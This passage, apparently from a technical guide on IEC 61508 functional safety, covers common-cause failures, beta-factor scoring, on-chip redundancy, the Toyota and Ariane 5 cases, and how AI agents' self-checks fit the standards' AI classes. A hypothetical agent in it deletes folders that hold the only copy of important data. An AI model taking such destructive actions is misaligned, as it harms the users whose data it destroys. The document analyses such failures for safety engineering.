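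This example of the score uses invented points. An on-chip watchdog and wires between the blocks add 8 points to the basic 33, making 41. Separate power pins subtract 6, temperature sensors that force a shutdown subtract 8, and testing for electromagnetic interference with an extra margin subtracts 5. The design passes at 22%. Without the temperature sensors it would score 30% and fail, however low its failure rate.

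Analog Devices' *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits* (2018) notes that 25% is high compared with the 1%, 5% or 10% in the general tables of Part 6. At 25%, as many as a quarter of one channel's failures may also disable the other, so the second channel can reduce dangerous failures at most fourfold, before counting the effect of the diagnostics.

Integration does lower the total failure rate. In the company's figures, two chips with half a million transistors each have 140 failures per billion hours between them, while a single chip with a million has 80. But if every failure is dangerous and undetected, the single chip is about three times as likely to lose both channels together. Two separate chips with a beta of 5% would lose both 3.5 times per billion hours, while two halves of one chip, with 40 failures each and a beta of 25%, would lose both 10 times.

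#### Is a fixed limit justified?

Kanekawa (2013), in *Potential of Fault-Detection Coverage by means of On-Chip Redundancy*, argues that 25% need not be a fixed limit for SIL 3. What matters is how often both channels fail without detection, which depends on β_IC, the failure rate λ, and the share c of common-cause failures that the diagnostics catch:

rate of undetected common-cause failures ≈ β_IC × λ × (1 − c)

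SIL 3 allows up to 100 dangerous failures per billion hours in high-demand mode. With no detection, a β_IC of 25% reaches that limit when λ is 400, and Kanekawa concludes that a design with fewer failures could have a higher β_IC. For two copies of the example controller, each with 600 dangerous failures per billion hours, the formula gives:

| β_IC | No common-cause failures detected | 60% detected | 90% detected |
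|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 198 | 79 | 20 |
| 25% | 150 | 60 | 15 |
| 10% | 60 | 24 | 6 |

By this calculation, better detection helps much more than going from 33% to 25%. But c is hard to estimate, because the heat or voltage dip that stops both channels may stop their tests too. A test that catches 90% of ordinary faults could catch a far smaller share of these shared faults. A fixed limit makes the claim depend less on the estimate of c, much as the architectural table makes it depend less on estimated failure rates.

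The same disagreement extends to SIL 4, which allows only 10 failures per billion hours. Kanekawa calculates that a single chip could meet this limit with redundant coding. A note in Annex E, which Microchip quotes, rules this out because nobody can yet take measures against every effect within one chip. The calculation may leave out some of those effects, so a low calculated rate does not answer the note's objection. *Analysis on the application of on-chip redundancy in the safety-critical system* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2014) found that the standard gives no specific explanation for its limit, but its own analysis of a programmable chip also put the maximum at SIL 3.

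Duplication doesn't protect against design mistakes either. Analog Devices gives some chips two grades, one for hardware and one for the rigour of their development. Two chips graded SIL 2 for hardware and SIL 3 for development can together support a SIL 3 function. If both grades are SIL 2, the pair reaches SIL 3 in hardware but stays at SIL 2 overall, because any design mistake is in both chips.

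#### A diagnostic on the same chip

Annex E seems to have been written with lockstep processors in mind. Analog Devices points out that the annex gives no guidance on independence between a circuit and its own on-chip diagnostics, or between two digital channels of different design. The company considers on-chip diagnostics fairly safe from shared faults, because they usually work differently from the circuit they monitor. It expects the main shared causes to be interference, overheating and supply faults, which could also affect a diagnostic on a neighbouring chip. Some assessors still insist on a separate chip for watchdogs and supply monitors, which are the last defence when other diagnostics fail, although the standard doesn't require one.

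Engineers keep building designs that fall into this gap. In their Chalmers University of Technology master's thesis, *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, Wen and Tan (2026) put two channels on one programmable chip. One runs on a built-in Arm processor core and the other on a processor made from the chip's configurable logic, with different memory and timing. Each channel reads the emergency-stop inputs separately, and the two check each other by exchanging messages. Using different processors reduces the chance of identical hardware errors, but an error in the common specification would still affect both channels.

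### The Toyota throttle dispute

Toyota recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 after reports of unintended acceleration, and the US road-safety regulator asked NASA to examine the throttle electronics. NASA's engineers reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that explained the large throttle openings drivers had described. They added that this did not prove such a fault could not occur.

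In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard a case about a 2005 Camry that had crashed in 2007, injuring the driver and killing the passenger. Michael Barr, a software engineer who studied Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that one task calculated the throttle angle and also ran many of the fail-safe functions meant to catch a wrong angle. If corrupted memory stopped this task, the throttle could stay open and those fail-safes would stop too. Barr also testified that the watchdog could not detect the death of most tasks, because a timer interrupt kept resetting the watchdog.

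The car had a second chip with its own check. According to Barr, that check reacted to a change at the brake pedal, so a driver who was already braking when the task stopped running might have had to release the pedal before the engine lost power.

The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. The company settled before the jury decided on punitive damages. Toyota denied that its software had caused the crash. Nobody produced a record showing that the task had stopped running in that car, and a flipped memory bit would have left no trace after the engine shut off.

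Barr's testimony and NASA's finding can both be right, because NASA was looking for a cause of the reported incidents, while Barr described what one failure could disable. An assessor deciding on credit for a fail-safe needs to know what such a failure could disable, and can find out without waiting for an accident. Even if the fail-safes in that task caught 90% of wrong throttle angles from other causes, they would catch none that occurred because the task itself had died.

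Barr also said that NASA had wrongly believed the car's main memory had error detection. If he was right, the case resembles the NRC's experience with the Common Q watchdog, where reviewers relied on a protection that existed only in the documents.

### Who may judge the claim

People who share an office, a manager or a deadline can make the same mistake. For plants that combine the control system and the safety system in one product, the 61508 Association (2023) recommends separate documents and test procedures, preferably separate design teams, and enough independence among the people who carry out the tests. A single company often builds both systems, so both may rest on the same assumptions.

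The 2010 edition sets a minimum level of independence for whoever carries out the functional safety assessment, the judgement on whether the system achieves the required safety. For the design and construction of the system, the minimum depends on the SIL:

| SIL | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person with no responsibility for the work |
| 2 | An independent person, or an independent department if the design is new or complex |
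| 3 | An independent department, or an independent organisation if the design is new or complex |
| 4 | An independent organisation |

An independent organisation has its own management and resources. New technology and a lack of experience with similar designs are among the factors that call for the stricter option for assessor independence at SIL 2 and SIL 3. Both would apply to a SIL 2 claim for an AI agent's self-check, so a colleague from the same department would not be independent enough to assess it.

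This table covers only the assessment. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1 adds a binding Annex B, which sets separate minimum levels of independence for verification, validation, and audit and assessment. Verification checks each stage of the work against its requirements, and validation checks the finished system against the safety requirements. The annex therefore applies to earlier decisions that an assessor may see only on paper, such as whether a colleague of the designer may sign off the failure analysis behind a coverage figure.

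## Common-cause failures and the beta factor

Few designs remove every link between two channels. The beta factor, β, accounts for the remaining links and largely determines how much a second channel helps. Self-tests can earn further credit here, because a designer may use a lower factor for failures that the tests reveal before the failures disable both channels.

### Shared causes

Rausand explains in *Common Cause Failures* that a common-cause failure needs both a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the reason one item failed, and the coupling factor is the reason others failed with it. Suppose a technician calibrates both pressure transmitters on a vessel against the same faulty gauge. The faulty gauge is the root cause, and its use on both transmitters is the coupling factor. A good gauge would prevent both errors, while using a different gauge for the second transmitter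 would prevent only the second error.

An engineer can add some shared causes to the calculation individually. For example, if both transmitters connect to the vessel through a single pipe, solids can plug the pipe and block both readings. The engineer can estimate how often this happens and include it as a separate item. β then covers the causes that are too numerous or too obscure to list.

It isn't always clear which causes belong in β. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a field study from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes a plant where several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. All the valves took their power from one hydraulic unit, which technicians had just overhauled, probably leaving air in the lines. This looked like a typical common-cause failure, but the study concludes that an analyst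 should ideally model such a unit as a separate source of failure.

### The beta-factor model

The nuclear engineer Karl Fleming introduced the model in 1974. It splits a channel's failure rate, λ, into two parts:

Independent failures: (1 − β) × λ

Shared failures: β × λ

*Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) describes Fleming's example of a pair of diesel generators, for which operating records from US nuclear plants gave a β of 13.3%. Each generator failed about once in 1,000 hours of running, so at that β both would fail together about once in 7,500 hours.

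In the beta-factor model, a shared failure disables every channel. This works well for two channels. With three or four, some causes will disable only two, so the model underestimates the system's reliability. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models in the Quantification of Common Cause Failures*, found 20 versions of the model, several of which were developed to deal with this problem.

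In its 1997 draft of Part 6, IEC adapted the model to equipment that tests itself. Suppose two controllers share a cabinet and the cooling fan stops. Both warm up, but at slightly different rates, and they fail at slightly different temperatures. The second may keep working for tens of minutes after the first fails. If the first controller's tests find the fault and close the valve in that time, the vessel is safe before the second controller fails.

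Frequent tests can therefore stop some shared failures from disabling both channels, but only if the failures are of a kind the tests can detect. IEC uses a separate factor, βD, for these:

Common-cause rate = β × λDU + βD × λDD

λDU and λDD are the rates of undetected and detected dangerous failures. The 61508 Association gives a β of 2% and a βD of 1% for processors. With these values, two copies of the example controller would have a common-cause rate of 0.02 × 60 + 0.01 × 540 = 6.6 failures per billion hours. If the 2% applied to all dangerous failures, the rate would be 12.

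### What a second controller adds

Suppose the pressure trip gets a second controller, and either one can close the valve. The plant still does yearly proof tests and repairs detected faults within eight hours. Three terms make up nearly all of the pair's PFDavg:

- Shared undetected failures: β × λDU × T₁/2 = 0.02 × 60 × 10⁻⁹ × 4,380 ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻⁶
- Independent undetected failures in both controllers: [(1 − β) × λDU × T₁]² / 3 = (0.98 × 60 × 10⁻⁹ × 8,760)² / 3 ≈ 0.09 × 10⁻⁶
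- Shared detected failures: βD × λDD × MTTR = 0.01 × 540 × 10⁻⁹ × 8 ≈ 0.04 × 10⁻⁶

The independent term is divided by 3 because it is averaged over the year. The probability that one controller has a hidden failure rises steadily from zero after each proof test, so the probability that both do rises with the square of the time since the test, and its average is a third of its final value.

The total is about 5.4 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for a single controller, so the second controller reduces the probability of failure by a factor of about 50. If the two controllers were fully independent, the factor would be about 2,900. Shared failures limit the improvement to roughly 1/β, which is 50 when β is 2%.

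The shared undetected term is about 60 times as large as the independent one. The two would be equal only if β were about 0.035%, far below any value that IEC considers easy to justify. A third controller of the same kind would add almost no benefit in this calculation, because it would reduce only the independent term.

Raising self-test coverage from 90% to 99% cuts λDU from 60 to 6 failures per billion hours and the shared undetected term to 5.3 × 10⁻⁷. This tenfold reduction assumes that the tests detect shared failures as readily as other failures. A voltage dip could disable the tests too, just as it could disable two channels on one chip.

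The lower factor for detected failures matters much less here. Using 2% instead of 1% would raise the third term only from 0.04 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.09 × 10⁻⁶, because a detected failure lasts eight hours. But repairs can take longer. Hauge and colleagues found in the SINTEF study that plants usually corrected detected failures within a few days but sometimes took several weeks. If a plant kept running for three weeks with both controllers down, it could not claim the lower factor, and shared detected failures would contribute 5.4 × 10⁻⁶, about as much as the undetected ones.

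### Scoring a design

Few companies have enough records of double failures to calculate β for their own equipment, so Annex D of Part 6 provides a checklist for estimating it. Govardhan Rao reports that the 2010 edition has 37 questions in eight groups. The scores below come from the 1997 draft.

The engineer scores the sensors, the logic and the actuators separately, because they face different conditions. Controllers usually sit in a protected room, for example, while transmitters may be outside on the pipework. Each "yes" earns points in one or both of two columns, X and Y. Here is one question from each group, slightly simplified, with its points for logic:

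| Group | Question | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Are the channels in separate cabinets? | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Diversity | Does one channel use electronics and the other relays? | 7.0 | 0 |
| Design and experience | Has the same hardware been in use in similar environments for over five years? | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Analysis and feedback | Do engineers fully analyse all field failures and use the results in the design? | 0.5 | 3.5 |
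| Procedures | Do technicians maintain the channels at different times, and let the self-tests run in between? | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Training | Do maintenance staff have training in the causes and consequences of common-cause failures? | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Environmental control | Do locked cabinets or similar measures limit access? | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Environmental testing | Has the system passed tests for heat, vibration, electrical interference and other relevant influences? | 10.0 | 10.0 |

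Column X scores measures that IEC expects to work better with diagnostics running. For example, relays and electronics are unlikely to fail at the same moment in an overheated cabinet, so the tests have time to react to the first failure. Column Y scores benefits that don't depend on diagnostics.

The engineer then needs a factor Z for the diagnostics. For logic, it depends on coverage and on how often the tests repeat:

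| Diagnostic coverage | Under 1 minute | 1 to 5 minutes | Over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 90% to below 99% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60% to below 90% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

For sensors and actuators, Z also goes up to 2.0, but the tests can be much less frequent. With 99% coverage, even a test every few days gives a Z of 1.0.

Two scores follow:

S = X + Y, which gives β

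SD = X × (Z + 1) + Y, which gives βD

The diagnostics therefore multiply the X points and leave the Y points unchanged. The same table converts either score into a percentage:

| Score | Logic | Sensors or actuators |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to below 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to below 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

IEC illustrates the method with two kinds of logic system, one with diverse channels and one that is merely redundant. "Good" tests have a Z of 2 and "poor" tests a Z of 0:

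| System | X | Y | S | β | SD | βD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse, good tests | 33.5 | 25.5 | 59 | 2% | 126 | 0.5% |
| Diverse, poor tests | 33.5 | 25.5 | 59 | 2% | 59 | 2% |
| Redundant, good tests | 21 | 23.5 | 44.5 | 5% | 86.5 | 1% |
| Redundant, poor tests | 21 | 23.5 | 44.5 | 5% | 44.5 | 5% |

The β values for the redundant systems come from applying the conversion table to their scores. The draft's example contradicts the table by listing a different value for these systems.

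Good tests reduce βD to a quarter of its value in the diverse system and to a fifth in the redundant one. They don't change β, because it applies to failures the tests don't detect.

The example controller would not get a Z of 2, because its coverage is only 90%. Its memory test also takes a full minute, and IEC counts the time needed to complete the whole set of tests, even if most of them run every two seconds. Its Z is therefore 0.5. With the diverse system's points, SD would be 33.5 × 1.5 + 25.5 = 75.75, which gives a βD of 1%. Speeding up the memory test would raise Z to 1.5 and SD to 109.25, but βD would still be 1%.

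#### Conditions for the reduction

A fast test justifies a reduction only if it leads to action before the second channel fails. The pressure trip meets this condition if a controller closes the valve as soon as it finds a fault in itself. IEC recognises that many process plants can't shut down within minutes and doesn't require them to, but a plant that keeps running gets no reduction for its logic. By the calculation above, a low-demand trip with quick repairs would lose very little without the reduction.

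Voting adds another condition, because two failed transmitters out of three can outvote the good one. The plant must repair the first failed transmitter or shut down within the claimed test interval, unless the system automatically lets either remaining transmitter trigger the trip and shuts the plant down if another fails.

The reduction also assumes that the tests are as trustworthy as the rest of the system. IEC warns that developers may take less care over test routines because they don't think the routines have a direct safety role.

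#### Large steps between values

Hauge and colleagues say one weakness of the checklist is its low sensitivity, since a designer usually has to improve several answers before β changes. For example, environmental testing is worth 20 points, more than any other question, and the diverse system's 59 points include half of them. In practice the answer has to be yes or no, so the real score would be 69 or 49. Both scores give a β of 2%, although βD would be 1% instead of 0.5% without the testing.

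A small change in a score near a boundary can make a large difference to β. The redundant system scores 44.5, so half a point more would reduce its β from 5% to 2% and its shared undetected failures by 60%. An assessor should therefore look closely at the weakest "yes" in any score just above 45 or 70.

Answering "yes" to every logic question on the checklist in the 1997 draft gives 112.5 points, so β for logic can't fall below 1%, and only βD can reach 0.5%.

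### The evidence behind the numbers

IEC said it knew of no data on common-cause hardware failures that it could use to calibrate the method, so it based the scoring tables on engineering judgement. It also called the case for a direct link between ordinary hardware failures and common-cause failures "tenuous", but said that the two correlate in practice. One likely reason is that equipment that often breaks down needs more maintenance, and each visit is another chance to make the same mistake on both channels.

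The SINTEF study tested such judgements against experience. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, covering three to four years at each. They did this with the plants' own specialists in meetings of three to five days. They counted the dangerous failures that the diagnostics had missed and identified those in which similar items had failed from the same cause at about the same time.

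| Equipment (number of items) | β in 2013 handbook | New β | Undetected dangerous failures that belonged to common-cause events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire dampers (458) | 5% | 20% | 23 of 44 (52%) |
| Process transmitters (1,746) | 6% | 15% | 32 of 112 (29%) |
| Fire detectors (5,921) | 7% | 15% | 19 of 65 (29%) |
| Gas detectors (2,239) | 7% | 15% | 20 of 74 (27%) |
| Shutdown valves (1,120) | 5% | 12% | 68 of 279 (24%) |
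| Blowdown valves (228) | 5% | 12% | 17 of 73 (23%) |
| Pressure safety valves (2,356) | 5% | 11% | 32 of 148 (22%) |

The new values are two to four times the old ones, and all seven are above 10%, the highest β the checklist can give for sensors or actuators. The study concludes that earlier reliability predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic.

The value of β can have a large effect on a safety claim. In the 61508 Association's data, one valve assembly has a PFDavg of about 9.2 × 10⁻³. If all of that comes from undetected failures, a pair of valves has a PFDavg of 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ with a β of 5%, which is in the SIL 3 range, and 1.2 × 10⁻³ with a β of 12%, which is in the SIL 2 range.

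These field values are still uncertain, partly because the same records can give quite different results. The level transmitters had 54 undetected dangerous failures. Thirteen of them occurred in just three common-cause events, which affected nine, two and two transmitters. Hauge and colleagues calculated β in three ways:

| Method | β |
|---|---|
| Divide the failures in common-cause events by all failures: 13/54 | 24% |
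| Treat each event as the failure of one pair: 6/(41 + 6) | 13% |
| Assume that the transmitters are in groups of nine, and weight each event by the share of its group that failed | 18% |

Much of the difference comes from the single event that disabled nine transmitters. The study also counted failures of similar items that did not back each other up, such as two blowdown valves on neighbouring sections of a plant, so the 24% is too high an estimate for a redundant pair. The study's recommended values for its equipment groups are roughly half or less of the simple share of failures in common-cause events.

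The comparison with the checklist's 10% limit also needs care. IEC says it set its percentages lower than usual because other parts of the standard should already have reduced systematic failures, but the field data include design and maintenance mistakes that got through anyway. A plant that follows the standard well might therefore do better than these averages. In the study, some installations had no common-cause events for certain equipment, while others had an excessive share. An engineer who has only the checklist score can't tell which kind of plant the equipment will end up in.

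The study gives no β for controllers because the plants did not label their logic components separately and there were too few undetected failures to analyse. The 2% in the two-controller calculation is therefore still a judgement. If the true value were 10%, the pair's PFDavg would be about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, five times as high. That would still be in the SIL 4 range, and the architectural table limits the pair to SIL 3 anyway.

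#### Too cautious or too optimistic?

Govardhan Rao of the train maker Alstom reports the opposite complaint, that the company found the checklist's β values too conservative. These values raised the calculated failure rates and led to extra safety measures that the actual risk might not justify. Alstom would benefit commercially from lower values, but the concern is reasonable, since unnecessary measures add cost and complexity.

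In Govardhan Rao's data, from a review of Alstom's safety reports, most of the 30 common-cause events had operational causes, but the checklist gives most weight to design. Govardhan Rao found that a system with no defences against operational causes would still get a β of 1% for logic and 2% for sensors and actuators. The 1997 scores give the same result. Without any points for procedures and training, the maximum score for logic falls from 112.5 to 89.5, which still converts to 1%. The checklist may therefore be too strict about the design of a well-run system and too lenient about how people operate it. The 30 events alone don't show whether β is too high overall, because that also depends on the number of independent failures.

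Experience also suggests that diversity does not always deserve its large credit. Hauge and colleagues point out that technicians get less practice with each type of device when a plant has many types, so they may make more mistakes. They consider diversity useful for measuring liquid level, where one measuring principle may not work for every density or composition, but less useful for valves and pressure transmitters. They also saw technicians replace failed detectors with the same type, or free a stuck valve with lubricant, without looking for the root cause, which leaves the other devices exposed to the same problem.

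### A proposal for more questions

IEC 61508 does not explain how it arrived at the points for each checklist question, which makes the checklist hard to extend. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) adds 33 questions, for a total of 70, and proposes a simpler score. Many of the new questions concern people, such as whether installers and testers have training in common-cause failures. Others ask whether the channels use separately developed software or were designed by independent teams.

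The method sorts the questions into ten groups. A group gets 1 point if every applicable answer is yes, 5 if at least half are, and 10 otherwise, so a lower total is better. The company's safety culture sets the maximum β, which is 10% if the culture is strong, 20% if it is moderate and 30% if it is poor. Then:

β = (total points / 100) × maximum β

The proposal's example is a set of three pressure sensors in an overpressure protection system at a company with a strong safety culture. One group gets 1 point, seven get 5 and two get 10, for a total of 56 and a β of 5.6%. With a poor safety culture, the same sensors would have a β of 16.8%.

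The method allows a β of up to 30%, so it can reach all the SINTEF field values, which the IEC checklist can't. Adding a question is also easier, because every answer within a group counts equally. But the equal weights are a judgement, as is the choice of 10%, 20% or 30%, which can triple the result. A group with 14 of 15 measures in place gets the same 5 points as one with 8. The example system is fictitious, and the proposal assumes half marks for nine of its ten groups. The example shows how to do the calculation but is no evidence that 5.6% is a better estimate than the standard's. The proposal also drops βD, so fast self-tests no longer earn a separate reduction.

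### Common-cause analysis in the third edition

In IEC's 2025 draft of Part 2, the new requirements on common-cause failures are in Annex E, "Common Cause Failure Analysis", which is binding. The annex covers the method of analysis, how common-cause failures propagate, the architecture and the analysis itself. It also lists common-cause initiators, which are events or conditions that can start such a failure, in a table that IEC describes as non-exhaustive.

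The checklist in Part 6 is only guidance, so the binding annex gives an assessor a firmer basis for asking how a particular cause could reach both channels. For the two controllers, an analyst could trace how losing the cooling fan would affect each controller, its self-tests and the circuit that closes the valve. A score of 59 doesn't show any of this. The analysis may also find a cause that the designer can remove, which is better than adding a percentage for it.

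Neither β nor βD covers mistakes in software that both channels share, because IEC limits the scoring method to hardware. Citations of Annex E should name the edition, because in the 2010 edition Annex E contains the rules for two channels on one chip.

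## Why software and AI faults fall outside the coverage figures

Diagnostic coverage, SFF and the beta factor are ratios of hardware failure rates. A mistake in the trip's program has no row in the controller's FMEDA, because code doesn't wear out and no handbook gives a failure rate for such mistakes.

Suppose the program stores the change between two pressure readings in a variable that is too small, so a very fast rise looks like a fall and the valve stays open. If the pressure rises that fast in one overpressure event in 50, the controller fails on 2% of demands, more than 70 times its calculated PFDavg of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. Its coverage is still 90% and its SFF is still 94%. A second controller with the same program would fail on the same demands.

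The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996 because of a software error. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to a number too large for its 16-bit variable. The rocket had two identical navigation units running the same software. Each detected the error and shut down as designed, within a tenth of a second of the other. Shutting down makes sense when one unit wears out and the other still works, but here both had the same fault. The board blamed the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures.

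ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) describes how engineers across functional safety also focused on random failures while safety functions were purely hardware, and turned to systematic failures as software took over.

### Systematic capability

For software, IEC relies on development requirements graded by systematic capability (SC), which its 2025 draft of Part 3 describes as a measure of confidence. The grades run from SC 1 to SC 4, and software for a SIL 3 function normally needs SC 3.

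Part 3 contains tables of techniques, each with a rating that depends on the level. These entries, slightly simplified, are from the 2010 edition:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that run every statement | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Tests that take every branch | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
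| Tests that show each condition affecting its decision | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Probabilistic testing | No rating | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| AI-based fault correction | No rating | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

A designer who omits a highly recommended technique, or uses one that is not recommended, has to justify the choice to the assessor. Following every recommendation still leaves some doubt. For example, tests could run every statement and branch of the trip's program with slow pressure rises and never reveal the error that occurs when pressure rises fast.

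According to IEC's summary of changes to Part 3, the third edition distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the SC its software achieves. It also adds requirements on regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken what used to work. For software used in diagnostics, it refers designers to Part 2, so an AI agent's self-check would need its own SC if someone claimed credit for it.

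The graded techniques fit a language model badly. The program that runs the model is ordinary code that repeats much the same arithmetic for every word, so a handful of prompts would execute most of its statements. Those prompts would not show how the model responds to a request to delete backups, because that depends on the parameters, the billions of numbers set by training.

TR 5469, adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), treats an AI system's code and its parameters separately. Engineers can often apply the existing principles of IEC 61508 to the code, and to parameters that an engineer sets by hand or can analyse after training. Neural networks often have parameters too complex for anyone to understand or verify, and ISO/IEC calls for different approaches to these.

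### Is an agent's bad decision systematic?

ISO/IEC, using IEC 61508's definition, calls a failure systematic if it is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" and only a change to the design, procedures or similar factors can eliminate it. An agent's mistakes can fit this definition even though they look like random failures, because a language model usually chooses each word partly at random and the same request can lead to different actions.

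Suppose a company uses an agent to clear out old backups. Some folders have "old" in their names but hold the only copy of something important. On tasks with such a folder, the agent deletes it in 60% of runs, and on other tasks it makes no dangerous mistakes. If one task in 20 has such a folder, the agent fails on 3% of tasks. Which runs fail is random, but the cause is how the agent interprets folder names, which is the same in every copy of the agent. Moving the agent to a new server therefore won't help, though clearer instructions, further training or a block on deletions might.

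One could object that a cause is hardly deterministic if it produces a failure in only 60% of runs. A steady 3% failure rate also looks as usable as a chip's, so an engineer might put it into the PFDavg calculation.

The first point is weak, because the random draw is in effect another input. With the same draw and exactly the same arithmetic, the agent would make the same choice. The second is stronger, but the 3% describes the agent together with its mix of tasks. In a department where half the tasks have a misleading folder name, the same agent would fail on 30%. A chip's failure rate also varies, with temperature for example, but a change in its inputs doesn't normally raise it tenfold.

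A systematic failure can still have a probability. Bev Littlewood and other reliability researchers have long argued that even deterministic software fails unpredictably, because nobody knows when the demands that trigger its faults will arrive. The trip with the programming error fails on 2% of demands, and that figure holds as long as the mix of demands stays the same. The IEC says that the probability of systematic failures cannot "in general" be quantified, which leaves room for particular cases where it can. But the engineer has to get the number from how the whole program behaves under realistic demands, because it can't be found by adding up component failure rates.

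### How the standards classify AI

The "not recommended" rating for AI-based fault correction dates from a time when AI in industry mostly meant systems of hand-written rules. Part 7 of the 2010 edition describes rules that engineers could derive from the specification and check against it. The rating applies to correcting faults, so it doesn't directly rule out an agent that only detects its mistakes and stops. An agent that repairs its own mistakes is much closer to what the rating covers. ISO/IEC notes that some other standards explicitly forbid AI.

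TR 5469 offers a more detailed scheme, with three classes of AI technology:

- **Class I:** Developers can build and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** Existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** Existing standards are not enough, and no known additional methods fill the gap.

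It combines the class with a usage level, which describes the AI's role:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions for the system automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, where it cannot make such decisions, for example because it only does diagnostics |
| B1, B2 | A development tool only, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions by the function under development |
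| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of separation such as a sandbox |

At level D, designers can apply existing risk reduction concepts to any class. At the other levels, class I technology can follow existing standards and class II needs additional requirements. For class III, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate methods when it published the report in January 2024. The scheme also assumes that AI at levels A to C stops learning before it goes into use, while AI at level D may continue learning.

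An agent's self-check that only alerts a person fits level A2. One that can stop the agent automatically looks more like A1, but the Bureau of Indian Standards text leaves room for judgement because the classification may depend on how critical the diagnostic is. Level C includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. The same self-check could therefore be at level C while nobody relies on it and move to level A when someone claims credit for it.

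### The third edition and TS 22440

TR 5469 is guidance, and its classification is only an example. The third edition of IEC 61508 brings the classes into the standard itself under the name "software technology classes", which IEC lists among the new definitions in Part 4. In the February 2025 draft of Part 1, IEC set out how far the standard applies:

| Class | Scope in the 2025 draft of Part 1 |
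|---|---|
| I | The standard applies |
| II | The standard applies in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | Not in the scope for software, but SILs can apply to the hardware that runs it |

Under the provision for hardware, a manufacturer could do an FMEDA on an AI chip, calculate its coverage and SFF, and describe it as suitable for a SIL 3 function. The analysis would cover hardware faults such as stuck bits and broken connections. A class III model running on the chip could still delete the wrong folder, and the chip's rating would not measure that risk.

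The draft scope clauses of Parts 1 and 3 differed. The clause in the Part 3 draft, which IEC also opened for public comment, lists class III software alongside classes I and II. It refers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 in a note instead of making TS 22440 a condition. IEC's summary of the final Part 1 does not quote the scope clause, so anyone planning a claim for class II or III software should compare the clauses in the published versions of both parts.

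A joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing TS 22440, according to the British standards body BSI. The German standards body DIN's project page for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, describes a set of requirements for use alongside functional safety standards. Part 3 will contain examples. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Further drafting and voting normally follow that stage, so the new edition of IEC 61508, expected in early 2027, could come out before all of TS 22440 is ready. Until TS 22440 is complete, a class II claim would rest partly on a draft.

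Claims of less risk reduction than SIL 1 requires may also face some scrutiny. SIL 1 starts at a tenfold reduction, so halving a risk falls far short of it. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a mailing-list post from October 2025, an engineer acknowledges the view that regulation should be light below SIL 1. He or she still argues for asking AI developers about requirements management, configuration management and solid proof that the concept works, and says the work on TS 22440 is moving in that direction.

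### The class of a language-model agent

Neither TR 5469 nor the 2025 drafts specifically assign language-model agents to a class. The closest statement is ISO/IEC's remark that deep learning models are "more likely" to be class II or III, while the underlying software libraries can be class I. In practice, the developer would propose a class and the assessor would accept or reject it.

There is a strong case for putting a general-purpose agent in class III. Nobody can verify its parameters by inspection, and there is no complete specification to test it against because a user may ask it for almost anything. TR 5469 lists a missing specification and limited test coverage among the main problems in verifying AI.

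A narrower function has a better chance of reaching class II. Suppose the self-check has to detect whether a command would delete files that someone opened in the last 90 days. Developers can define the right answer and collect thousands of real commands to test the check on. But ordinary code could do this by reading the dates, and such a check would be class I. Class II is most plausible for questions that people can answer reliably but simple rules can't settle, such as whether a planned deletion matches a written request.

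Measurements might supply some of the additional methods that class II needs. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent's rate of unsafe actions, its use of confirmation steps and how easily people can interrupt it could serve as quantitative evidence in a functional safety analysis. The framework is not a safety standard. The value of an unsafe-action rate as evidence depends on how many tasks it covers and how closely they match real use.

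### Getting a number from experience

#### Proven in use

An element counts as proven in use if its operating record shows that dangerous systematic faults are rare enough for the claimed SIL. The 2010 edition requires the record to cover a specific configuration of the element. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently similar, and users must have recorded failures reliably.

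For a function in continuous use, the failure-free time needed to show a failure rate below λ with confidence C is:

t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

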